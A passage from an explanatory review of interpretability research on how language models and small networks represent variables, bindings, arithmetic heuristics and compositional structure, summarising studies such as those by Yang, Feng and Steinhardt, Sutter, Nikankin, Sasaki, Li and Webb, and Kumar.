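2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the marks from earlier examples to predict whether the next token should be A or B.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that the predicted letter stands for and output it.

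To find the first two kinds of head, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. For example, one prompt might end with "sun box" and follow ABA, while the other ends with "box sun" and follows ABB, so the answer to both is "sun". Copying the activations for "repeat the second item" from the second prompt into the first should change the first prompt's answer to "box". If a head had only stored the word "sun", copying its activations would leave the answer unchanged. To find retrieval heads, they used pairs with the same rule but different answers, so that a successful copy would transfer the word itself.

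They scored each head by how far the copy moved the model's preference:

score = (new − old, after copying) − (new − old, before copying)

"New" and "old" are the model's raw scores for the predicted answer and the original one. Only a small share of the heads had a significant effect, and they appeared in the expected order. When the researchers switched off heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the lower-scoring heads from the same layers to get the same drop.

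A high score shows that a head pushes the answer in the right direction, but the push may not change the answer. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* gives stronger evidence. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%. Copying activations from the second stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common.

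Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and other Llama-3.1 models they tested. The older GPT-2 models did badly on the task and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also reports symbol abstraction heads in transformers trained from scratch.

The heads' outputs were somewhat more similar when the tokens were the same, so they carried some information about the tokens. But a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the output meets the requirement of independence from content.

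It is less clear how general the mechanism is. In the main task, "A" and "B" could just mean "the first item" and "the second item", so the experiment may have found a pointer to one of two positions, which is still a variable but a very limited one. The same three stages appeared when models completed letter-string and verbal analogies. However, the heads that mattered for verbal analogies overlapped little with those for the other tasks, so the models seem to have several specialised versions of the mechanism instead of one general one.

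### Labels that tie words together

The third stage works only if the model can connect "A" with the right token. Yang and colleagues assume it does this with binding IDs, which *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found in earlier models.

Their main task used short texts that place each person in the capital of some country, such as Alice in France's and Bob in Thailand's. The model then had to say which city Bob lives in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a label to each word's vector, and that words which belong together get matching labels:

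- vector at "Alice" = Alice + name label 1
- vector at "France" = France + country label 1
- vector at "Bob" = Bob + name label 2
- vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + country label 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's. Unlike a tensor product, this scheme doesn't require multiplication, because each word keeps its own vector and the labels only link them.

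The researchers estimated the difference between labels 1 and 2 by averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries. They then used this difference to exchange labels in LLaMA-30b:

| Labels exchanged | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero is more informative than accuracy near 50% would have been, because a model that had lost the information about who lived where would still be right about half the time. This model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of labels made them match again, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

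The labels also carried over between tasks. With three people and three countries, where chance was 33%, accuracy was 88% using label differences from the same task, 80% using those from a task about fruit and 71% using those from one about coloured shapes. It was only 47% using differences from a set of short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound words in another way, so it does not use these labels for every task.

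A later paper, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), examines what the labels represent. It identifies a small subspace that records whether a pair came first, second or third in the text, and shows that changing the activations in that subspace changes which words the model pairs. This fits the earlier results, in which moving a word's activations to another position hardly affected the answer. The model seems to assign the label by order and then store it in the vector, so the label moves with the vector.

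*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that order is only one of three ways to retrieve a bound word. Suppose the text says that the coffee is in box M and the jam is in box Z, and the question is where the jam is:

- With the positional mechanism, the model works out that jam is in the second pair and fetches the second box.
- With the lexical mechanism, it finds the pair that contains "jam" and fetches that pair's box.
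- With the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer that leads directly to "Z", which fails if "Z" isn't in the text.

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer. If a model uses more than one, swapping the variable that a single mechanism uses may have only a partial effect, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has no variables. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers subspaces for the positional and lexical mechanisms. For the positional mechanism, it contrasts the box at the same place in the order as the queried item with the other boxes. For the lexical mechanism, it compares each prompt with a copy that asks about a different item.

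Models may also work without an up-to-date record of where each object is. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when objects move between boxes, models tend to gather the relevant parts of the text when asked about a box, instead of updating a record of its contents after each move. The two-layer transformers in the counting task worked in much the same way.

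### Any network can match any algorithm

The most serious objection to this kind of evidence is that a flexible enough map between activations and variables can do the computing itself.

In the four-input network, for example, the raw inputs don't contain a variable for "the first two match", because the network hasn't compared them yet. But an experimenter could replace x₂ with a "match" value that is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't. This loses no information, since x₁ and the match value determine x₂. To swap the match value, the experimenter changes it and converts the result back into ordinary inputs. For the target 1, 1, 0, 1, changing "match" to 0 gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and the network outputs "yes", as the algorithm would. Every such swap would succeed, even though the comparison happens entirely in the experimenter's map between the inputs and the match value.

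Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that swaps use only values that can arise from real inputs. The proof relies on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
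3. In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets the map recover the exact input from the activations and look up the values of the algorithm's variables for that input. The third lets it convert the edited variables back into activations that produce the required output. Real networks may violate these assumptions in places. For example, some language models might be unable to produce certain tokens. But Sutter and colleagues give good reasons to think they roughly hold in practice.

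The researchers tried to train such a map, because a proof that one exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving was named first or second. The language models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

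They reached 100% intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights by using a reversible neural network as the map. This goes further than the theorem, because a random network doesn't solve the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

### Why linear maps are different

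A linear map can't produce the match value, because no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ is 1 whenever they are equal and 0 whenever they aren't. It could swap the difference x₁ − x₂ instead, but the network itself uses that difference in its first step. More generally, the proof relies on a map that can treat every activation as a separate case, but a rotation applies the same weights to all of them. A rotation of 16 numbers has only 120 adjustable parameters, far too few to memorise thousands of inputs.

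The results for linear maps were also more believable, because their accuracy on the Pythia models rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. But results from linear maps can also be unreliable. A rotation of 1,000 numbers has about 500,000 parameters, which leaves room for overfitting, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that linear maps scored higher than the network did on the task. Grant and colleagues' flexible maps were linear too, and they fitted two different programs.

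Restricting the search to linear maps would be justified if networks stored all their variables linearly. But only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is safe to assume, so a linear search could miss variables that a network uses. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may be too weak to find a variable, while an unrestricted map will find it whether or not it is there. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis but say they can't justify this formally.

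One argument for linear maps is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output, so it can use a linearly stored variable immediately. This makes linear storage convenient but not necessary, since a layer can also apply a nonlinear step to those sums.

Testing on new values is a better safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. A real variable should work for names that weren't used to find it, just as a reusable part should pass the held-out combination test. Geiger and colleagues point out that, long before neural networks, philosophers worried that a loose enough mapping would let almost any physical system count as running any program. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach this problem.

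By this standard, the evidence for binding IDs is strongest. Feng and Steinhardt calculated an average difference without training a map, added it to activations for other names and countries, and found that it often worked in other tasks. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of whole attention heads, also without a trained map, although they selected the heads by their effects. The counting results depend more on the map, and the cases where only a flexible map worked are weak evidence for any particular program.

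Another option is to compare networks with each other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each procedure. They then measured how well a linear map could convert one transformer's activations into another's. Average similarity was 0.43 among the procedures that sort the list, but 0.01 between those and the procedures that count. A researcher could therefore build a network known to use variables and measure how closely a trained network resembles it, though this still requires a good guess about the algorithm.

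### Does the output jump or slide?

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave open whether the variable is discrete. An interchange intervention only inserts values that occurred on some real input, so it never reveals what happens between them. To find out, an experimenter can move the activations gradually from one value to the other:

h(t) = h + t (v₂ − v₁)

Here h is the original activation vector, v₁ is the part of h that holds the variable, v₂ is the corresponding part from another input, and t goes from 0 to 1. As in the earlier example of gradually changing cats to dogs, a sudden switch in the output suggests that later layers treat the variable as discrete, while a steady change suggests that they treat it as a quantity.

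The choice of output measure matters. Language models turn raw scores into probabilities with a softmax, which can make a steady change look like a switch. Suppose the difference between the scores for "cats" and "dogs" falls evenly from +10 to −10:

| Distance moved | Difference in raw scores | Probability of "cats" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | 99.995% |
| 25% | +5 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | −5 | 0.7% |
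| 100% | −10 | 0.005% |

The probability stays near 100%, drops sharply and then stays near zero, even though nothing in this model represents the animal discretely. Experimenters should therefore plot the difference in raw scores, which would also have flat stretches if the code were discrete.

When Gupta and colleagues moved weekday activations around their circle in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day. The softmax probably doesn't explain this, because the output changed more smoothly when they intervened in a late layer, whose activations also go through the softmax.

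By contrast, binding IDs work as pointers but don't meet the requirement of a finite set of values. Feng and Steinhardt removed these labels from two pairs of words in LLaMA-13b and replaced them with mixtures of real labels, keeping one pair's label fixed while varying the other's across a plane. When the two labels were close together, the model was right about half the time, as if it couldn't tell the pairs apart. When they were far apart, it was consistently accurate, even with labels well outside the range of the real ones. So the model has no fixed list of labels, and almost any vector in the plane works if it is different enough from the others.

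One way to test whether a counting network treats the count as discrete or continuous would be to set the count to 3.5 and look at the activations after the next response. The new value should be close to 2 or 3 if the network treats the count as discrete, and close to 2.5 if it treats it as continuous. The final output is less useful for this test because a network always produces a whole number of responses.

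## When does a network rely on many partial cues instead?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a step-by-step procedure such as subtracting column by column and borrowing where necessary. Given a problem like 226 − 68, many neurons each respond to some pattern in the problem and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it.

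Three invented rules show how this can work. The first raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180, the second does so for every answer that ends in 8, and the third for every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 0 and 999, these rules fit 31, 100 and 333 numbers respectively, but only 158, the correct answer, fits all three. A few such rules can produce an exact answer because each is reliable, though incomplete, whereas the 52% cues in the earlier voting example were often wrong.

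### How the heuristics came to light

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching between problems such as "21 + 17 =" and "226 − 68 =" to find the components that affected the answer. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The feed-forward layers at that position, which process each token separately, then produced the answer.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the performance. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers plotted the activation of each important neuron for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others responded to remainders, digit patterns or two equal numbers. Of the important neurons, 91% matched at least one type of heuristic, but the criteria were somewhat lenient, because a match required only about 60% overlap and the researchers chose the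 types after looking at the neurons.

The interventions are better evidence. Switching off every neuron of one heuristic type cut accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where that type applied, and did less damage to other problems. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a problem did far more damage than switching off the same number from heuristics that didn't apply.

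The problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The mistakes therefore didn't come from a shortage of heuristics.

### Digits, words and code

All these problems used digits and operators. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons also handle word problems and Python code. In three Llama 3 models, they ranked the neurons separately for each format and identified those shared by all three formats. For addition and subtraction, keeping only these shared neurons in the later feed-forward layers preserved nearly all performance, while removing them quickly destroyed it.

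The team then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. But the successful run had already reached the right answer, so the copied activations may have carried over that answer instead of repairing the calculation.

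The roles of the shared neurons are also less consistent across formats. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of these neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, although most of the others matched some of the same types. The model reuses these neurons across formats, but each one contributes only part of an answer.

### Partial cues can make up a variable

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied largely the same models and described an algorithm for addition. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 3, 13 and 23, for example, share a position on the circle with period 10, which records the last digit. To add two numbers, a model combines their positions on each circle, much as one adds hours on a clock.

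The two accounts can describe the same neuron. If a neuron is active when a sum ends in 3, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a remainder heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads one part of the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the positions, and they accept their algorithm may be one of several methods the models use together.

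Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence that the partial cues form a variable. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could have moved six places around it.

To show this, the team took the part of the activations that holds the result in month questions and copied it into ordinary additions. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" to a month question, tended to produce February. When the model had named the wrong month, copying still recovered the right sum 63% of the time. Many of the model's errors therefore came from converting the sum to a month.

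The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form groups, each of which tracks the sum on a circle with a different period. No group holds the whole sum, but together they produce a value that an experimenter can transfer from one task to another, so "without algorithms" is too strong a description of addition in this model. However, the transfers often failed, and the team had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to change the sum by moving the activations around them.

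### A shortcut that predicts its own errors

If a network relies on a shortcut, its errors should occur where the shortcut fails. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, applied this idea to models that write answers one digit at a time, from left to right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the middle column carries. The middle digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the last column does. The researchers proposed that the models look only one column ahead and therefore have to guess whenever the middle digits add up to 9.

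In tests of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, first-digit errors were concentrated in these cases. The researchers calculated that the shortcut should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to Gemma's 97.1% and not far from Mistral's 94.6%. But this calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs 10% of the time, so the prediction should be about 95%, which Gemma exceeds. Even if all Gemma's errors were in the hard cases, it would have got about 71% of those right, so it probably isn't just guessing.

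### Is 110 cm or 1.2 m larger?

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses against each other more directly. To decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, a model could convert both lengths to one scale and compare them, or it could weigh two cues, that 110 is the bigger number and that a metre is the bigger unit.

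To measure how close a comparison is, the team used:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, s(u) is the size of a unit in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger, and a margin of 1 means it is ten times as large. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04.

Near-ties separate the two hypotheses, as these comparisons show:

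| Comparison | Margin | Bigger numeral | Bigger unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km or 2 mm | 6.40 | 5 km | 5 km |
| 1.1 m or 1.2 m | −0.04 | 1.2 m | Neither |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | −0.04 | 110 cm | 1.2 m |

Both hypotheses predict a strong preference for 5 km over 2 mm. Comparing 1.1 m with 1.2 m involves the same lengths as comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, so a model that uses only the converted lengths should treat these two comparisons alike. A model that weighs cues should have a clear preference between 1.1 m and 1.2 m and a weaker one between 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but the centimeter is the smaller unit. Among metric units, these cues conflict whenever two nearly equal lengths are given in different units, since each unit is at least ten times as large as the next one down.

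Models also make more mistakes when the two quantities they compare are close. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but 75–79% when they were within a factor of about 1.6.

### Predicting the preference

Sasaki and colleagues measured how much more probable Qwen3-4B-Base made one answer than the other. They then used 20,000 comparisons of metric lengths to fit models that each predict this preference from a weighted sum of a few quantities. The scores below are the share of variance explained on new comparisons. A score of zero is about as good as always predicting the average preference, and a negative score is worse. Near-ties are comparisons with margins between −0.2 and 0.2.

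| Information used | All comparisons | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Which numeral is bigger and which unit is bigger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact differences between the numerals and between the units, in logarithms | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| The two converted quantities | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Which numeral is bigger | 0.553 | −0.195 |
| Which unit is bigger | 0.373 | −0.503 |

On near-ties, the signs of the two differences explain 0.763 of the variance, compared with 0.035 for the converted quantities. The exact differences explain almost as little, so the advantage comes from using only the signs.

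Part of the gap arises because a weighted sum of converted quantities can't switch sharply from one answer to the other at a tie. But a clear gap remained when the team used small neural networks as the predictive models. On near-ties, the converted quantities then explained 0.359 of the variance, while the two differences explained 0.736.

Neither the bigger numeral nor the bigger unit predicts near-ties well on its own. If Qwen usually followed one of these cues when they conflicted, that cue would. The cues seem to roughly cancel in those cases, so much of the 0.763 probably comes from pairs in the same unit, such as 1.1 m and 1.2 m, where Qwen has a clear preference.

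The cue hypothesis predicts this, but Qwen might instead compare numerals directly when the units match and convert between units inaccurately when they don't. Fitting the predictive models only to near-ties between different units would help distinguish these explanations.

The signs did similarly well for imperial lengths (0.710), metric masses (0.723) and mixed metric and imperial masses (0.635). They failed for mixed metric and imperial lengths, scoring −0.060, about the same as the converted quantities. One likely reason is that a metre is only 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is bigger helps little. Cues that also recorded the rough size of the differences scored 0.303.

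The pattern for metric lengths also held in larger Qwen models and in two Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Over all comparisons, the signs explained 35–54% of the variance that the margin left unexplained in the six models shown, while the converted quantities explained at most 2%.

### Are the two differences inside the model?

The team then used distributed alignment search, the rotation method from the previous section, to change Qwen's activations. They replaced the numeral difference with the one from a second question and the unit difference with the one from a third. Averaged over three layers, Qwen gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time. In a comparison with matched examples, replacing the two converted quantities produced the predicted answer 80.8% of the time. Chance was 50%.

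This is good evidence that Qwen's activations contain separate comparisons of the numerals and the units, and that these comparisons affect its answer. But it isn't evidence that Qwen combines them crudely. The researchers predicted each answer by adding the exact differences and checking whether the total was positive. That total is the margin, so this rule is correct. A network that stores both differences cleanly could still weight them correctly or incorrectly. The evidence for crude weighting comes from the errors and the predictive models.

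The 80.8% also suggests that Qwen has some information about the converted quantities. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that exact and heuristic calculations may coexist in one model, and that their preferred explanation is only the best of those they tried. They did test some obvious alternatives, such as comparing first digits or counting digits. Combined with cues about the units, these explained at most 0.186 of the variance on near-ties.

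### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

A network can store the right answer to a comparison and still give the wrong one. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Linear probes read the correct answer from the activations 93–99% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time. Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, so it was right 50% of the time, while its probe was 96% accurate.

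The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the probes on this task but gave the models only one example. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Still, a probe that recovered the length of 110 cm in metres wouldn't settle the dispute about Qwen.

### When a reliable mechanism loses the vote

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models typically run several mechanisms of very different quality at once. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found a clear case in a simple programming task, closing the right number of brackets. In seven models, they checked which of four tokens, containing one to four closing brackets, each component favoured.

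In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head was almost 100% accurate for all four bracket counts, while the whole model averaged 96%. No other head or neuron was reliable for all four, and 27 heads and 852 neurons were reliable for only one. Many components also raised the scores of wrong answers along with the right one, and the model made errors when these unreliable contributions outweighed the reliable ones.

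Rai and colleagues then amplified the most reliable components, which raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%, so these models already had what they needed to solve the task. If amplifying a few components also made Qwen reliable on questions like "110 cm or 1.2 m?", its errors would be due to how it weights its components rather than to a missing ability.

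## What makes training produce one structure or the other?

To learn why training gave a language model reliable variables in some places and many partial cues in others, researchers would need to retrain it under different conditions. That would cost too much, so they train small networks from scratch and change one condition at a time.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb trained networks on the ABA and ABB patterns that Yang and colleagues had given to Llama. Each prompt has one complete example and the first two tokens of another. The correct next token is "hat" after "cup key cup, hat pen" and "pen" after "cup key key, hat pen". Li and Webb drew random tokens for every prompt, so in the basic task no token's identity indicated the rule. Their main network was a 12-layer transformer with about 90 million parameters.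 It had the same design as the smallest GPT-2 but a smaller vocabulary.

### Flipping the rule

The third token settles which rule applies, because it repeats either the first token or the second. Li and Webb averaged the activations at that token over 1,000 ABA prompts, then over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation z at the third token in every layer:

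new z = z − average for ABA + average for ABB

The tokens stay the same. If the network uses the same code for "repeat the second item" whatever the items are, it should now answer "pen" instead of "hat". The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the answer changes this way.

Because the averages come from other tokens, a high flip rate is good evidence that the model encodes the rule independently of content. It isn't evidence that the code has parts that can be recombined, since the rule has only two values here and a single on-off feature could encode it.

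| What varied | Least diverse training | Most diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of tokens that always play one role | 100%: near 0% | 0%: 98% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

More diversity raised the flip rate in every comparison, but some of the comparisons are less informative. With 200 prompts, the network fitted its training data but failed on new prompts, so the low flip rate only confirms that it hadn't learned the task. In the last comparison, the ten rules were five-token patterns such as ABABA, so pattern length changed along with the number of rules.

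The experiment on roles is the most informative. In its extreme version, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. If "cup" is always an A, the network can tell from seeing it in third place that the rule is ABA, without comparing it with the first token. As more tokens were tied to one role, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, but accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its ceiling.

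Li and Webb exposed this with a reversed-role test, which swapped the two groups of tokens, so that tokens that had always been A now appeared as B, but kept the rules the same. The swap should not affect a network that compares tokens. With 100 tokens, networks trained without the bias passed and networks trained with the full bias failed. With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed at every level of bias. Li and Webb also measured this experiment's flip rates on reversed-role prompts, so the low flip rate and the failed test are not independent evidence.

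### A switch that accuracy doesn't show

With only 50 tokens, the transformer reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%. The flip rate rose sharply only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. This resembles grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training data. But here the network was already right on new prompts before the flip rate rose, so the change was not visible in its accuracy.

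Timing might also explain why two of the flip rates differ so much. The role experiment seems to have used 100 tokens, and its flip rate without bias was 98%, but the two-rule network with 100 tokens had a flip rate of only 5%. If the flip rate at this vocabulary size rises long after accuracy does, the result depends heavily on when one measures it.

A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the first phase. It took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the other solution.

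It is unclear what that other solution was. Li and Webb describe it as statistical, but no token favoured either rule in the 50-token experiment, so the network couldn't have relied on the frequencies of individual tokens. It might have learned a separate detector for each of the 50 tokens, or it might have had a variable for the rule somewhere else. The intervention changes only the third token's activations, and a transformer can compare the earlier tokens at the last token instead, much as the counting transformers recomputed their count at every step. A flip rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that a transformer has no variable for the rule.

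### Does the architecture matter?

Transformers have several features that might make symbols easier to learn. Li and Webb removed three of them, one at a time, from networks trained with 10,000 tokens:

- They gave the feed-forward layers separate weights for each position. The flip rate was still 100%.
- They made attention use the same vectors to look for information, to match it and to pass it on. The flip rate was again 100%.
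- They replaced the dot product that attention uses to compare tokens with a small learned network. The flip rate averaged about 90%.

They then removed attention altogether. A plain multilayer perceptron, which takes in all the tokens as one long vector, reached 100% accuracy in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer, and responded to biased roles in much the same way.

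A second task gave similar results. The networks received two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", and had to output one person's attribute. Swapping the average codes for "first pair" and "second pair" flipped the answer 100% of the time in both kinds of network. Tying tokens to roles during training reduced the flip rate to 44% in the transformer.

Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. That is reasonable for the architectural features they removed. But all their networks, including the perceptron, used the same vector for a token at every position and again to read out the answer, so the fillers were reusable by design. The experiments show that training can produce a general code for a rule without attention, but they don't show that it would have produced reusable fillers without this design.

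Li and Webb's experiments also leave many questions about large models unanswered. The small transformers developed only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models, in which attention heads mark a token as a repeat of A or B. To apply the rule, the small transformers gradually rotated the codes of the last two tokens until the correct one lay where the output layer would read it. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules would produce the missing stages, but haven't tested this. They also say it is unclear how a model would switch from one solution to another when it has mixed data, long training and further training afterwards.

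Words in ordinary text are strongly tied to roles, so people can usually find the subject without any grammatical cues. This should favour shortcuts. But language models also have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and in the reversed-role test a large vocabulary overcame even a complete bias. These experiments don't show which influence is stronger when a model is trained on ordinary text.

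### Inside two identical skulls

Kumar and colleagues are much less optimistic about ordinary training. They hypothesize that gradient descent towards a fixed goal tends to produce a fractured entangled representation, which splits a single concept into disconnected copies (fracture) and mixes those copies with unrelated concepts (entanglement). The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities apart.

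Their main evidence is the pair of networks that draw the same skull. One evolved on Picbreeder, a website that showed people 15 pictures at a time, each drawn by its own small network. Users picked the pictures they liked, and the site produced the next 15 by mutating and combining those pictures' networks, sometimes adding neurons. Users could arrive at a skull without aiming for one. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. To make the second network, they gave the same layers random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

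Since the input is a pixel's position, each neuron's activations over all inputs also form a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and stay that way, with distinct neurons for the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, they are an irregular patchwork, and left and right match only in the final output. Changing one weight of the evolved network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing any single weight of the trained network just distorts the picture. The evolved and trained networks for a butterfly and an apple differed in the same way, and one weight in the evolved apple network swings only the stem.

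The trained network might have a tidy code along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked this by plotting the principal components of each layer and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and they still found disorder. But principal components are only one choice of directions, so they could still have missed a tidy code.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning determines which structure forms. Among the Picbreeder skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before the skull did, a rough face came next, and later pictures inherited both. Gradient descent instead trained a network on the finished skull from the start. An earlier study by Woolley and Stanley is consistent with this. Networks evolved to match a given Picbreeder image ended up with far more neurons and connections than the networks that first produced those images,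 which suggests that the fixed goal matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

### What a single picture can't show

One serious limit of the comparison is that the network was trained on every pixel it had to colour. It could learn each half of the skull separately, so learning the symmetry had no benefit. If one half had been hidden during training, the network would at least have needed the symmetry to colour that half correctly.

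The weight test also favours Picbreeder. It changes a network's weights and checks whether the picture is still intact, which is almost exactly the kind of robustness that Picbreeder's process selected for. Users chose among mutated copies for many generations, so a network whose weights could change without ruining the picture had an advantage.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify the code, and suggest testing this by training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight. For language models, their evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 could do both, which might mean it has a single procedure or that its separate procedures cover more cases.

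In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but changed the shape of the network. They repeatedly removed one neuron from each pair in the same layer with nearly identical activations, then retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left visibly more symmetrical neurons. The effect was strongest at a particular depth for each picture and weakened quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

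The score is the share of weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object. This is a doubtful measure of reusable parts, because a weight with no effect would also count. Still, three standard pruning methods all scored zero with the same number of weights, so the choice of connections made a difference.

Architecture mattered in Do and colleagues' experiments but hardly at all in Li and Webb's, perhaps because of the data. Thousands of tokens in random combinations make shortcuts impractical, but when a network learns a single picture, only its design can rule them out. Do and colleagues also report that the structure disappeared when one network had to draw three pictures. This suggests that more data may not help, although three separate pictures have much less in common than a thousand pictures of skulls would.

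### Does the difference matter later?

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether a tangled code does harm even when the output is perfect. They retrained the picture networks on only part of an image. In one case, the skull's mouth gradually opened and closed 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face drawn by the trained network steadily decayed.

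The evolved network's advantage has limits. Both kinds of network forgot a lot when the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side, which doesn't fit the evolved network's symmetry. Lehman and Stanley also generated most of their targets by varying one of the evolved network's weights, which might have produced the advantage. To check, they used an image-editing model to make a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network forgot less on these too, though not every target made this way worked equally well.

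Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more in every task. This is consistent with Li and Webb's smaller transformer, which had less capacity for alternatives and learned a general code directly.

### Training for regularity

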